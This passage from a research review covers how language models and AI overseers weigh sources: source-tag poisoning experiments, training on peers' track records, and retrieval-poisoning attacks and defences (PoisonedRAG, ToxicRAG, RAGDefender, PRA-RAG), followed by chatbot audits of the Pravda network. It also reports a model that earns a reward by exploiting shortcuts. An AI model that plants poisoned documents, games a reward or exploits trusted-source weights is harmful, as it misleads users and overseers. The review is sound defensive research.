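"Reliable" here means consistent with the rest of the training text, so the method has the same weakness as truth discovery. The researchers warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could make a bad source look consistent.

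### How strong the effect is

The effect depended on how well the tag predicted whether a definition was right. When half the definitions under each tag matched the answers, the tag made no difference. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one 5%, the tag mattered more than the evidence. The model absorbed the reliable tag's few false definitions more than the unreliable tag's few true ones, even though its training answers contradicted the false ones and confirmed the true ones. A source could therefore earn trust by being right nearly all the time, then plant an occasional lie in a model even when other training text refutes it.

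The effect was stronger in larger models and first became noticeable at about one billion parameters. The researchers expected this, because a model can detect that a definition conflicts with the answers only if it has learned the relevant facts, such as that Socrates did not live in Britain. They also found the effect in Llama 2 7B, in an image-recognition network and, weakly, in a tiny language model they trained from scratch on number puzzles. But on the direct questions about names, the effect appeared only when the definition put the person's real name last.

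The effect also depended on batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update to its parameters. It weakened as batches grew and effectively disappeared when each batch contained almost the whole data set. Accuracy on everything else fell too, so large batches may have made the model learn less overall.

In the strangest result, the model was better at naming who was behind an alias when the definition carried a third tag, first introduced in the second stage, than when it carried the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they merged the two stages into one. Perhaps the first stage had taught the model to discount the bad source but not to favor the good source over an unfamiliar one. If so, a discredited source could regain full trust by changing its name.

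### Two possible mechanisms

One possible explanation is gradient alignment. A gradient shows how to change a model's parameters to reduce its error on an example. Training on small batches tends to favour parameter settings where the gradients of different examples point in similar directions. If a definition and a question about the same alias have aligned gradients, learning the definition also improves the answer. In the first stage, this alignment helps when the definition has the reliable tag, but makes wrong answers more likely when it has the unreliable tag.

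Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the alignment after the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. The gradients of definitions with the reliable tag were indeed closer in direction to those of the matching questions. The batch-size result also fits this explanation, because the tendency towards alignment should weaken as batches grow. However, the squared distance between the gradients was no smaller for the reliable tag, probably because its gradients were also larger. The cause of the alignment is also still unclear.

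The other explanation, selective retrieval, is that the model stores definitions slightly differently depending on their tags, and learns to retrieve the reliable ones when it answers questions. To test this, the researchers trained probes to predict from the model's activations which tag an alias's definition carried. The probes failed with the standard definitions, which began with the tag, but succeeded when the alias came first. The model therefore probably does not recall a source's tag when it answers, although it could still retrieve selectively in a way the probes missed.

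The two explanations are compatible, since one is about why training produces the effect and the other is about how the model represents it. If the probe results are correct, this kind of learning has a drawback for oversight, because a model that has absorbed a claim without keeping track of its source may be unable to discard it when the source turns out to be dishonest.

### Source labels in real pretraining

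Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial data. Other researchers have since added source labels to the ordinary web text that models first train on, mainly for efficiency. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) made training more efficient by putting each document's web address before its text. It left the addresses out in a final phase so that the model could work without them. Tests with scrambled addresses suggested that the main benefit comes from grouping documents by source, which does not require knowing which sources are good.

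*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens, or pieces of text, to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. Adding scores for each document's educational quality did not noticeably change how fast the model learned. But in experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with such labels did worse on short prompts, which contained little text from which to infer the missing label.

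These studies show that models can learn more efficiently when they are given the source of a text, but they did not test whether models give more weight to claims from accurate sites. The near-zero source discernment in Learn2Discern suggests that ordinary training on web text teaches models little about which sources are accurate, or at least little that they use. Some models strongly prefer certain outlets, but Khan and colleagues do not determine which stage of training produces those preferences.

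### Training on final answers

An overseer usually needs to judge sources that were not in its training data, so it must read their records in the prompt. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, trained small models to do this. Each prompt showed five earlier questions with answers from two other models, called peers, then a new question with the peers' answers. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. In some prompts the peers also gave their reasoning on the new question.

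The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. They rewarded correct final answers. A model could have earned the reward every time by working out which peer had the good record and copying that peer.

Two tests checked whether the models had learned to do so. In the flip test, the peers swap roles on the new question, so the one with the perfect record is wrong and the other is right. A model that relies on the record should do badly. In the all-wrong test, both peers give wrong answers to the new question, so the model has to solve it alone. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5-3B after training, on mathematics problems (Math500) and programming problems (LiveCode):

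| Test | Math500, answers only | Math500, with reasoning | LiveCode, answers only | LiveCode, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.0% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Flip | 62.2% | 81.1% | 67.6% | 89.2% |
| All wrong | 5.4% | 48.7% | 12.2% | 32.4% |

Swapping the roles made little difference, especially when the model could read the peers' reasoning. The model had learned mainly to judge the answers and arguments it was shown, and made little use of the record. The reward could not prevent this, because it was the same for a correct answer however the model had reached it.

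The all-wrong test shows how much the model had come to depend on its peers. The same model trained to work alone solved 64.9% of the mathematics problems. The version trained with peers solved only 5.4% when both peers were wrong, so it was mostly choosing between their answers.

### Judging the peers first

Zhou and colleagues' remedy, Epistemic Context Learning, splits the task into two steps. In the first, the model sees only the past questions and answers, and writes a summary of how reliable each peer is. In the second, it sees this summary, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the history. The model therefore has to judge the peers' reliability before it sees their new answers.

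The split helped even without training. On LiveCode with answers only, it raised Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 50.0% to 75.7%, the same level that training had reached with a single step.

The researchers then added a second reward. At the end of the first step, the model had to name the most reliable peer, and it earned a point for naming the right one. These are the results for each combination:

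| Training | Math500, answers only | Math500, with reasoning | LiveCode, answers only | LiveCode, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, reward for the answer | 73.0% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| One step, rewards for the answer and the name | 62.2% | 75.7% | 55.4% | 82.4% |
| Two steps, reward for the answer | 75.7% | 94.6% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| Two steps, rewards for the answer and the name | 81.1% | 100% | 89.2% | 100% |

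The reward for naming the reliable peer raised accuracy in every column in the two-step version but lowered it in every column in the single-step version. In the single-step version, the model could see the new answers when it named a peer. Zhou and colleagues observed that it earned the extra reward by exploiting misleading patterns in those answers instead of studying the record. The two-step version removes this shortcut because the model names a peer without seeing the new answers.

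The rise from 73.0% to 81.1% on Math500 amounts to only three more correct answers, since every Math500 score is a multiple of 1/37, which implies a test of 37 questions. The LiveCode scores imply a test of 74 questions, so the corresponding rise there, from 75.7% to 89.2%, amounts to ten more correct answers.

### Deceptive peers and larger models

A harder test used four peers and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions. In the adversarial version, a single model wrote all four peers' arguments, so writing style revealed little about which peer had the right answer. The model justified the right answer for one peer and argued confidently for wrong answers for the other three.

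The table shows accuracy when the peers gave only their answers. "No record" means the model saw the peers' new answers without the history. "Record" means it used the two-step method and named the most reliable peer. In the flip columns, the model used the same method, but the peer with the good record was wrong on the new question.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: no record | Record | Record, flip | GPQA: no record | Record | Record, flip |
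|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-8B (trained) | 71.1% | 83.3% | 62.2% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% | 77.5% | 82.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% | 87.5% | 97.5% | 35.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro reached 100% on GPQA with the source's record, up from 90.0% without it. But the GPQA test had only 40 questions, so the gain is four questions and could be luck. The MMLU-Pro test was also small, with 90 questions, but Gemini 3 Flash's gain of 12 questions there is much harder to attribute to chance.

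Zhou and colleagues did not train the larger models, so their results show that these models can use a source's record when a prompt makes them study it first. The evidence on whether training improves this ability is mixed. In the adversarial MMLU-Pro test, training raised the two-step accuracy of Qwen 3-8B from 70.0% to 83.3%, but slightly lowered that of the smaller Qwen 3-4B, from 84.4% to 82.2%.

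The gains were smaller when the peers were ordinary models of different strengths, all trying to answer correctly. Following the strongest peer, Gemini 3 Flash, did little to help the two Gemini models. The researchers suggest that a peer with the same knowledge as the overseer has little to add, however reliable it is.

### When a trusted source turns hostile

The flip columns show how much accuracy a model can lose by relying on a record. Gemini 3 Flash answers 90.0% of the GPQA questions correctly on its own, but only 35.0% when a peer with a perfect record gives a wrong answer. It also scores 35.0% when all four peers are wrong, so having the right answer available from another peer makes no difference.

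These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the trusted peer can lie before using the record becomes worse than ignoring it. On GPQA, using the record gains Gemini 3 Flash 10 points when the trusted peer is honest. When the peer lies, accuracy is 62.5 points lower than when it is honest, so the break-even point is lying on 16% of questions. On MMLU-Pro it is about 43%. An adversary that lies only on the most important questions would lie much less often than either figure.

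Zhou and colleagues also gave the model its own independent answer to consider alongside the peers' answers. In the all-wrong test on GPQA, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 35.0% to 55.0% and DeepSeek V3.2's from 45.0% to 65.0%. Both scores are still well below what the models achieve alone. They recommend adding adversarial examples to training.

Adding such examples carelessly could teach a model to distrust everyone. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) found this with misleading hints in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*. They trained models to prefer the right answer in pairs of one right and one wrong answer. When every training prompt contained a misleading hint, Llama-3.2-3B resisted such hints slightly better but did much worse when a hint was correct. Their own method uses each pair four times, with a misleading hint, a correct hint, an irrelevant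 passage and no added text. In Qwen3-4B, this reduced the share of correct answers that a misleading hint overturned from 35.0% to 16.3%, without lowering accuracy in the other three conditions.

The model could already answer the training questions without a hint, and the hints came without the source's record. The method therefore teaches a model to keep a correct answer under pressure, which is useful but doesn't help an overseer that has no answer of its own.

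Some recent systems address sources that turn hostile, but they combine the answers with formulas instead of training the overseer. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) estimates the reliability of three models from questions with known answers, then weights their votes by the log-odds of that reliability. About 25 such questions were enough. In one test on true-or-false claims, two of the models behaved well on these calibration questions and then turned hostile. The weighted vote was right only 17% of the time, compared with 37% for a plain majority vote, because the hostile models kept the high weights they were given during calibration.

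Recalibration raised accuracy to 45% when the two models were hostile in only 20% of the calibration cases, and to 72% when they were hostile in all of them, because the formula then counted their votes as evidence for the opposite answer. Stan and Napoletano also compared each model's pattern of errors between calibration periods to detect changes. This picked up hostile behaviour once it made up about a fifth of the new period, but could miss it when it made up less than about a tenth. Recalibration therefore limits how long a hostile source keeps its influence, but cannot prevent its first lies.

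*MiniRep* (2026) addresses the same attack with a voting rule that combines each agent's reputation with a check of the current answer, and limits the influence of groups of near-identical agents. Among systems that do train a model, *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents to protect the interests of the people they represent. The opponent they train against never learns, whereas a real adversary could adapt to what the agents had learned.

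The risk of misplaced trust grows if capable models already check a partner less when it has a clean record. In repeated games, *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) found that four capable models checked a partner's work about 60% to 85% less often once the partner had proved reliable. Claude Opus went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3, and GPT-5.1 from 2.8 to 0.4. A single early failure by the partner kept the number of checks higher, but the number fell again in later games.

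### Records without known answers

The record in Epistemic Context Learning is unusual in showing the peers' past answers without marking which ones were right, so the model has to work this out for itself. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen 3-8B named the reliable peer about 87% of the time when the peers gave only their answers. On GPQA, where it is less able to judge the past answers, it did so 40.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Gemini 3 Flash, which can answer most GPQA questions, did so 92.5% of the time.

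The method therefore works best for models that need it least. An overseer that cannot answer the current question may also be unable to judge a source's answers to earlier questions that were equally hard. A record built from easier questions or trusted checks would help only if the source behaved the same way on hard questions. Zhou and colleagues' experiments did not test this, because the past and current questions came from the same collection.

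Marking the past answers would make the adversarial test very easy. The reliable peer has five right answers and the others have none, so under the formula from Huang and colleagues, the reliable peer's next claim multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 6, while a claim from any other peer divides them by 6. The model never has to compare a source that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time. It also never has to recognise that no source is reliable, and the naming step requires it to choose one.

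Both training rewards also require someone to know the correct answer or which peer is reliable. This is acceptable if the skill carries over to questions without known answers, but the experiments did not test that. Qiu and colleagues used peer prediction to train a model without an answer key, but they trained it to give better answers, not to judge other sources.

A trained overseer whose only evidence was the sources' own claims would also face the ambiguity that limits truth discovery. When two of Stan and Napoletano's three models were hostile, a standard truth-discovery algorithm was right 17.5% of the time, and the mirror-image solution was right 82.5% of the time.

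### New kinds of source

A skill that works only for sources in the training data would be little use for oversight. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, the second stage used new aliases but the same two tags, so the model applied what it had learned to new claims from familiar sources. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) shows much stronger transfer of this kind. The researchers used reinforcement learning to make models believe false statements that carried a special tag in the prompt. The models then accepted 74% to 100% of tagged falsehoods from two collections outside the training data, including the claim that the abolitionist Harriet Tubman was born in Barnstable.

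A model can therefore learn to trust a tag across many kinds of claim. But this tag marked falsehoods, so it had no good record to justify that trust, and anyone able to copy such a tag could make the model believe almost anything. An overseer needs to be able to judge an unfamiliar source by its record instead of its tag.

*Whose Facts Win?* fine-tuned a model to ignore repetition, and the training carried over to new types of source. But learning to ignore repetition is simpler than learning to estimate a source's reliability from its past claims.

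Zhou and colleagues varied the number of peers from two to four and the length of the history from two to eight questions, and their method kept its advantage. But the peers were always language models answering multiple-choice questions, and every peer answered every question. A newspaper chooses which stories to cover, and a database may have accurate company addresses but ownership information that is years out of date. To use the track record of such a source, a model would have to decide which past claims are relevant to the new one, and the training gave it no practice at that.

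## Retrieval poisoning tests and the defences tried against them

An overseer that uses retrieval-augmented generation gets its sources from a program called the retriever, which selects the few documents in a collection that best match the question. If outsiders can add to the collection, as they can on the open web, they can plant a document aimed at a particular question.

### Reaching the model and changing its answer

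A planted document succeeds only if the retriever fetches it and the model then gives the attacker's answer:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{fetched})\times P(\text{answer changes}\mid\text{fetched})$$

PoisonedRAG (Zou and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic demonstration of retrieval poisoning. The attacker could add documents to the collection but could not alter the existing ones, the question or the model. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) recount in *TRIS* that five planted documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time, even when the model could otherwise answer correctly. The attack works on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages. The collection's size gives little protection because the model receives only the few passages that the retriever ranks highest, and the planted documents can take five of those places.

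*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allowed the attacker one document per question. The attacker knew the question but had no access to the retriever or the model. Against four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions from Natural Questions and 61% to 63% from MS MARCO. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one document, it succeeded on 74% to 80%. PoisonedRAG, when limited to one document, succeeded on 22% to 46% of questions across the three collections.

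The results on Natural Questions and HotpotQA overstate how well the attack works. The Natural Questions index held only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones, so the retriever was almost certain to fetch a planted one. The MS MARCO index was more realistic, with 9,139 genuine passages. There the retriever fetched a planted document for 66% of questions, and when it did, the document nearly always changed the answer. PoisonedRAG's single documents reached the model more often, on 88% of questions, but changed the answer on only 34% to 43%. A document's rank in the search results is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it will do.

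The attackers in these tests knew the exact question, which someone planting documents on the web usually would not. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the query the attacker knew, and measured only whether a planted document reached the top ten results. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and abstracts, an attacker who knew the whole claim always succeeded, even with one document. On 162 longer claims, an attacker with five documents succeeded 39.5% of the time when they knew two random words of the claim (about 20% of its distinctive words), and 89.5% of the time when they knew four (about 40%). An attacker who can guess roughly what an overseer will ask may therefore not need the exact wording.

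Planted documents can also be effective together when none is persuasive alone. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) tested attacks using five planted documents per question, each supporting the false answer only mildly, across 108 combinations of data set, retriever, model and database. Retrieving five documents instead of two raised the attack's success rate by 7.6 percentage points on average, because the model received more of the planted documents together. Most of the planted material passed as normal on the researchers' own measure of how suspicious a text looks.

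Adding a clean second database lowered the attack's success rate by 8.4 points. Poisoning that database too raised the rate by 11.0 points, to slightly above its level with a single poisoned database. The second database was a copy of the first and contained no new evidence, so it can only have helped by supplying more copies of the honest documents.

### Filtering by the features of the text

The simplest defences look for oddities in the text. One method rejects documents to which a language model assigns low probability, but attackers can use language models to write their documents, and the results often read more smoothly than real web pages.

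Another method rejects documents that share too many words with the question, but good documents tend to use those words too. Sung and colleagues measured the resulting loss in search quality on a standard scale from 0 to 1. A lenient version removed every document planted by an attacker who knew the full question. On SciFact without any planted documents, it lowered search quality only from 0.465 to 0.440. On NFCorpus, a medical collection with short queries, it halved search quality from 0.267 to 0.134. Stopping most attackers who knew only four words required a much stricter version, which reduced search quality to 0.082 on SciFact and 0.065 on NFCorpus.

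Bin Munir and colleagues combine three filters in their Tri-Layer Sieve:

- The cluster filter sorts the fetched documents into three groups by meaning, using a different model from the retriever's, and keeps the largest group.
- The wording filter drops documents whose opening closely matches the question.
- The memory filter has a language model answer the question without any documents, then drops documents that clearly contradict its answer.

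By default the memory filter runs only when the other two disagree. Against PoisonedRAG, with five planted documents per question and 50 documents fetched, the sieve cut the attack's success from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. Accuracy on Natural Questions recovered from 33% to 74%, close to the 76% without an attack. The wording filter alone cut the attack's success on Natural Questions to 4%.

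An attacker who knew the sieve's design but not its settings could adapt documents to evade the wording filter, and the retriever still fetched them nearly as often as the originals. On Natural Questions, the adapted documents succeeded 45% of the time with no defence and 32% with the cluster and wording filters. Running the memory filter on every question lowered their success rate to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16 to 19 seconds per question.

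The memory filter helps only if the model can already roughly answer the question from its training. The filter made no judgment on any of ten questions about events after the model's training.

### The voting guarantee

Other defences compare the documents with one another. RobustRAG (Xiang et al., 2024) established the approach of answering from each document separately and then combining the answers, so that a planted document cannot affect how the model reads the others. The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. Planted documents cannot change the result if the leading answer from the other documents is ahead by more votes than there are planted documents.

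Suppose an attacker replaces *m* of the fetched documents. Each replacement can take at most one vote from the leading answer and give at most one to a rival, so it narrows the lead by at most two. If the leading answer has *a* votes and its closest rival has *b*, the attacker cannot change the winner as long as

$$a-b>2m$$

If ten documents produce a vote of 7 to 2, with one document giving no answer, the lead is five. Replacing two documents could narrow the vote to 5 to 4, but the winner would stay the same. Replacing three could change the winner by making the vote 4 to 5. The limit of two replacements holds whatever the planted documents contain.

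An overseer sees the votes only after any attack, but the argument also works in reverse. If the vote is 7 to 2 and at most two of the ten documents are planted, the same answer would have won with honest documents in their place.

The winning answer can still be false under this guarantee, since seven honest documents may repeat the same mistake. The overseer must also know an upper limit on *m*, which they cannot learn from the votes. Even when the vote is unanimous, the guarantee holds only if fewer than half the documents are planted, which means at most four out of ten.

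Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, tested RobustRAG beyond that limit, with four planted documents for every honest one. On Natural Questions with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the attack succeeded 69% of the time against RobustRAG, compared with 89% without a defence.

### Certifying a group of documents

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, apply the majority principle to groups of documents instead of answers. Their system works in four steps:

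1. Fetch eight documents and form all 56 possible groups of three.
2. Represent each group as a vector, a list of numbers that captures its meaning.
3. Find the group whose vector lies closest to a majority of the others.
4. Give the language model a weighted average of the vectors for that group's documents.

The guarantee requires more than half the groups to be free of planted documents. One planted document leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20. The guarantee therefore covers one planted document out of eight, while a unanimous vote among eight separate answers would tolerate three.

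PRA-RAG certifies how far an attack can move the resulting vector, and does not certify that the answer stays correct. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the average limit under PoisonedRAG was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Vectors at 90 degrees to each other are unrelated, so this limit allows a large change in meaning. The better evidence for the method is its measured accuracy. Each cell below gives the percentage of right answers without an attack, the percentage under attack, and the attack's success rate:

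| Model and questions | No defence | RobustRAG | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 61 / 26 / 46 | 67 / 66 / 9 | 60 / 62 / 1 |
| Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | 58 / 33 / 18 | 61 / 66 / 12 | 57 / 63 / 1 |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 55 / 17 / 48 | 57 / 56 / 24 | 49 / 37 / 3 |
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 67 / 31 / 45 | 48 / 40 / 8 | 53 / 49 / 1 |
| Vicuna-7B, MS MARCO | 73 / 35 / 33 | 59 / 40 / 7 | 63 / 68 / 1 |
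| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 55 / 23 / 43 | 44 / 31 / 10 | 50 / 49 / 0 |

PRA-RAG blocked the attacker's answer most often, but with Mistral, RobustRAG gave more correct answers under attack on all three collections. Without an attack, PRA-RAG lowered Mistral's accuracy by 1 to 6 points and Vicuna's by 5 to 14. RobustRAG lowered Vicuna's accuracy by 11 to 19 points but slightly improved Mistral's. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, and RobustRAG took about 26.

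Accuracy was sometimes higher under attack than without one, so differences of a few points in these comparisons probably mean little. Tan and colleagues also give the share of planted documents as 20%. With eight documents, that is between one and two, so some tests may have gone beyond what the guarantee covers. RobustRAG's results can also vary widely. Bin Munir and colleagues built a simplified version whose accuracy under attack on HotpotQA was 5% in one run and 53% in a smaller run with the same voting rule. They could not explain the difference.

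### Treating similarity as a warning

RAGDefender, the system that Kim and colleagues propose, treats close similarity between documents as a sign of an attack. Planted documents for the same question resemble one another because they all promote the same false answer. On MS MARCO, their average similarity was 0.976 on a scale where 1 means identical, while legitimate passages averaged 0.309. For questions that a single passage can answer, RAGDefender splits the retrieved documents into two groups. It estimates the number of planted documents as the size of the larger group if more than half the documents share the same key terms, and as the size of the smaller group otherwise. It then removes that many documents, starting with those most similar to others.

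This method can work even when most of the documents are planted. In the test where RobustRAG let 69% of attacks through, RAGDefender let through 2%. It took under a second per question without a graphics processor. When there was no attack, it lowered Gemini's accuracy by 2% and had no measurable effect on the accuracy of the other models. RAGDefender did worse in some complete RAG systems. In BlendedRAG, with six planted documents for every genuine one, it reduced the attack's success rate only from 90% to 62%.

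*Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) tested RAGDefender with one planted document among five. RAGDefender lowered accuracy by five points on each of three collections, compared with no defence. This is probably because a single planted document has no other planted document to resemble, so the two most similar documents are often both honest, and RAGDefender removes one of them. Reprinted news stories could cause the same error.

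Dekel and colleagues' own defence changes how the model reads. A language model normally processes the fetched documents as one long text, so its representation of each document depends on those before it. Their method, sparse attention, blocks this influence between documents. The model can still draw on all of them when it processes the question and writes its answer. These are the attack's success rates on Natural Questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

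| Planted documents among those fetched | No defence | RAGDefender | Sparse attention | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| 2 of 5 | 52% | 19% | 39% | 16% |
| 1 of 10 | 36% | 18% | 10% | 6% |
| 3 of 10 | 55% | 20% | 43% | 14% |

Sparse attention works best against one planted document and RAGDefender works best against several, so combining them is the safest choice when the overseer doesn't know how many planted documents to expect. Using a larger model alone gave little protection. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model with no defence gave the attacker's answer 39% of the time when one of five documents was planted.

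Sparse attention also lowered accuracy when there was no attack. On HotpotQA questions with only honest, relevant documents, three models lost 3 to 7 points, though a short period of extra training recovered the loss. Sparse attention requires access to the model's internal workings, so an overseer cannot add it to a model available only through a company's interface.

### Reporting the disagreement

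A system can also report when documents conflict, as *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) is designed to do. A small model reads each fetched passage and divides a total weight of 1 between the possible answers and "undecided". The system then combines the passages one at a time. Whenever two passages support different answers, it moves 60% of the conflicting weight to "undecided". It answers directly if the final undecided weight is below 0.35, describes the disagreement if it is between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to answer if it is higher.

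Suppose an honest passage gives its answer a weight of 0.8, a planted passage gives a false answer the same weight, and each leaves 0.2 undecided. The conflicting weight is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and the weight left undecided by both passages is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Adding 0.6 of the conflicting weight to that 0.04 gives a final undecided weight of about 0.42, and the system reports a disagreement.

If a second planted passage follows, the undecided weight falls to 0.22 and the false answer's weight rises to 0.71, so the system states the false answer directly. If the honest passage comes last instead, the undecided weight is 0.47 and the system reports a disagreement. The result therefore depends on the number of planted passages and the order in which the system combines planted and honest passages.

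Hossain and colleagues tested the system on ambiguous questions from CRAG, a benchmark for RAG systems, but not on planted documents. Unsupported or contradicted claims appeared in 34.8% of its responses, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, an earlier method that checks the quality of the fetched documents. The system properly described 51.2% of conflicts, compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG, and it declined to answer more often (39.2% of questions versus 25.1%). The two were about equally accurate on standard CRAG questions.

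### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that works against a published attack may fail once attackers adapt to it. Only some of these systems have faced such a test. The success rates below are for Natural Questions, but the models and the numbers of planted documents differ, so they do not rank the defences:

| Defence | Attack success without and with it | Test against an attacker who knew it |
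|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | 46% → 9% | None in these comparisons; voting tolerates any text within its limit |
| PRA-RAG | 46% → 1% | None; its bound assumes an attacker who knows the retriever |
| RAGDefender | 89% → 2% | Success of 5% to 15% on MS MARCO |
| Sparse attention | 41% → 17% | Better than ordinary attention in two tests |
| Tri-Layer Sieve | 67% → 3% | Success of 15% with the memory filter always on |
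| EvidentialRAG | No attack tested | None |

Kim and colleagues' attacker made the planted documents less similar to one another, but RAGDefender still reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 15%. Other ways of disguising the documents worked no better. Dekel and colleagues gave one attacker the honest documents and let another revise a planted document after seeing the system's response. Bin Munir and colleagues' attacker knew how the sieve worked but not its clustering model or thresholds. They leave better-informed attackers to future work. None of these researchers tested a defence against the mild documents that Pereira and colleagues studied, although such documents are a natural way to evade a filter that looks for strong similarity.

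### Asking who wrote the documents

None of the six defences in the table uses the identity or track record of a document's source. They count documents, compare their content, separate them, or check them against what the model learned in training. Voting fails once most of the retrieved documents are planted, and one actor can publish under many names. RAGDefender can still work when most documents are planted, but it relies on the planted documents being more alike than the rest.

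Some systems do use information about the source. Sung and colleagues cite ReliabilityRAG, a 2025 defence based on signals of each document's reliability. Reliability-Aware RAG weights sources by their estimated accuracy.

Weighting votes by each source's record also changes the voting guarantee. Suppose each document's vote has its source's weight, and the attacker takes over sources whose documents have a total weight of *W*. By the same argument as before, the attacker cannot change the winner as long as the winner's lead in weight exceeds 2*W*. With log-odds weights on a yes-or-no question, a source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of about 2.2, and a source with no record has a weight of zero. Three agreeing documents from independent 90% sources then outvote any number of documents from sources with no record. Their answer still wins if the attacker takes over one of the three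 sources, since the original lead of 6.6 exceeds twice 2.2, or 4.4. The attacker's strength now depends on how much trust it can acquire rather than how many documents it can write.

This protection fails if planted documents from unknown sources fill the search results, because the vote then has no honest documents to count. The retriever must therefore use the sources' track records too. The weight must also be assigned to whoever controls the text. Tan and colleagues assume an attacker who can publish on open platforms such as Wikipedia, where a single score for the whole site would give a planted passage the trust that other editors had earned.

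## What deployed AI assistants do with unreliable sources

In laboratory poisoning tests, researchers write the planted documents and choose how many honest ones surround them, whereas assistants that search the live web retrieve documents from publishers with their own aims and budgets. The best-studied of these publishers is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averages only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) argues from this mismatch that the network targets search engines and AI models more than human readers.

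### Two audits of the Pravda network

NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread and put each one to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. When NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's platform, Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots treated the ban as real, although it never happened. Fifty-six responses (12%) linked to Pravda articles.

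*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an academic reply in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, found much lower rates. The study tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 in April 2025 with 13 prompts, running each prompt on each chatbot four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned claims that major media had widely debunked, and five concerned obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories. Of the 416 responses, 5% confirmed a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim.

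Part of the gap between 34% and 5% comes from scoring. NewsGuard counted a response as misinformation even if it urged caution, while the academic researchers counted only responses that confirmed the claim. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, and a third of its prompts came from a user who wanted misinformation. Those 150 prompts could account for almost all of the 151 responses that repeated a claim, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how often someone who asks in good faith gets misinformation. The academic researchers also complain that NewsGuard did not release its full set of prompts, which makes the audit hard to repeat.

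The academic figures are low overall but differ widely between products. Copilot gave only 104 of the 416 responses but almost all of the 34 that cited Pravda, so it cited the network in nearly a third of its answers. About ten of the 34 presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", as if a propaganda site were an ordinary source.

### Gaps in coverage

The academic researchers attribute the citations to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have published little about. All 34 citations came from the ten narrower prompts rather than the three on widely debunked claims. If the network had "groomed" the models by flooding the web until they absorbed its views, the researchers would have expected citations across all kinds of prompts.

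Three broad prompts to one chatbot are weak evidence for that conclusion, but a separate study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, also supports it. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek one neutral, one biased and one malicious question on each of five heavily reported subjects, including NATO, peace talks and war crimes. Each question was asked in five languages. Only two links in the 300 responses led to the Pravda network.

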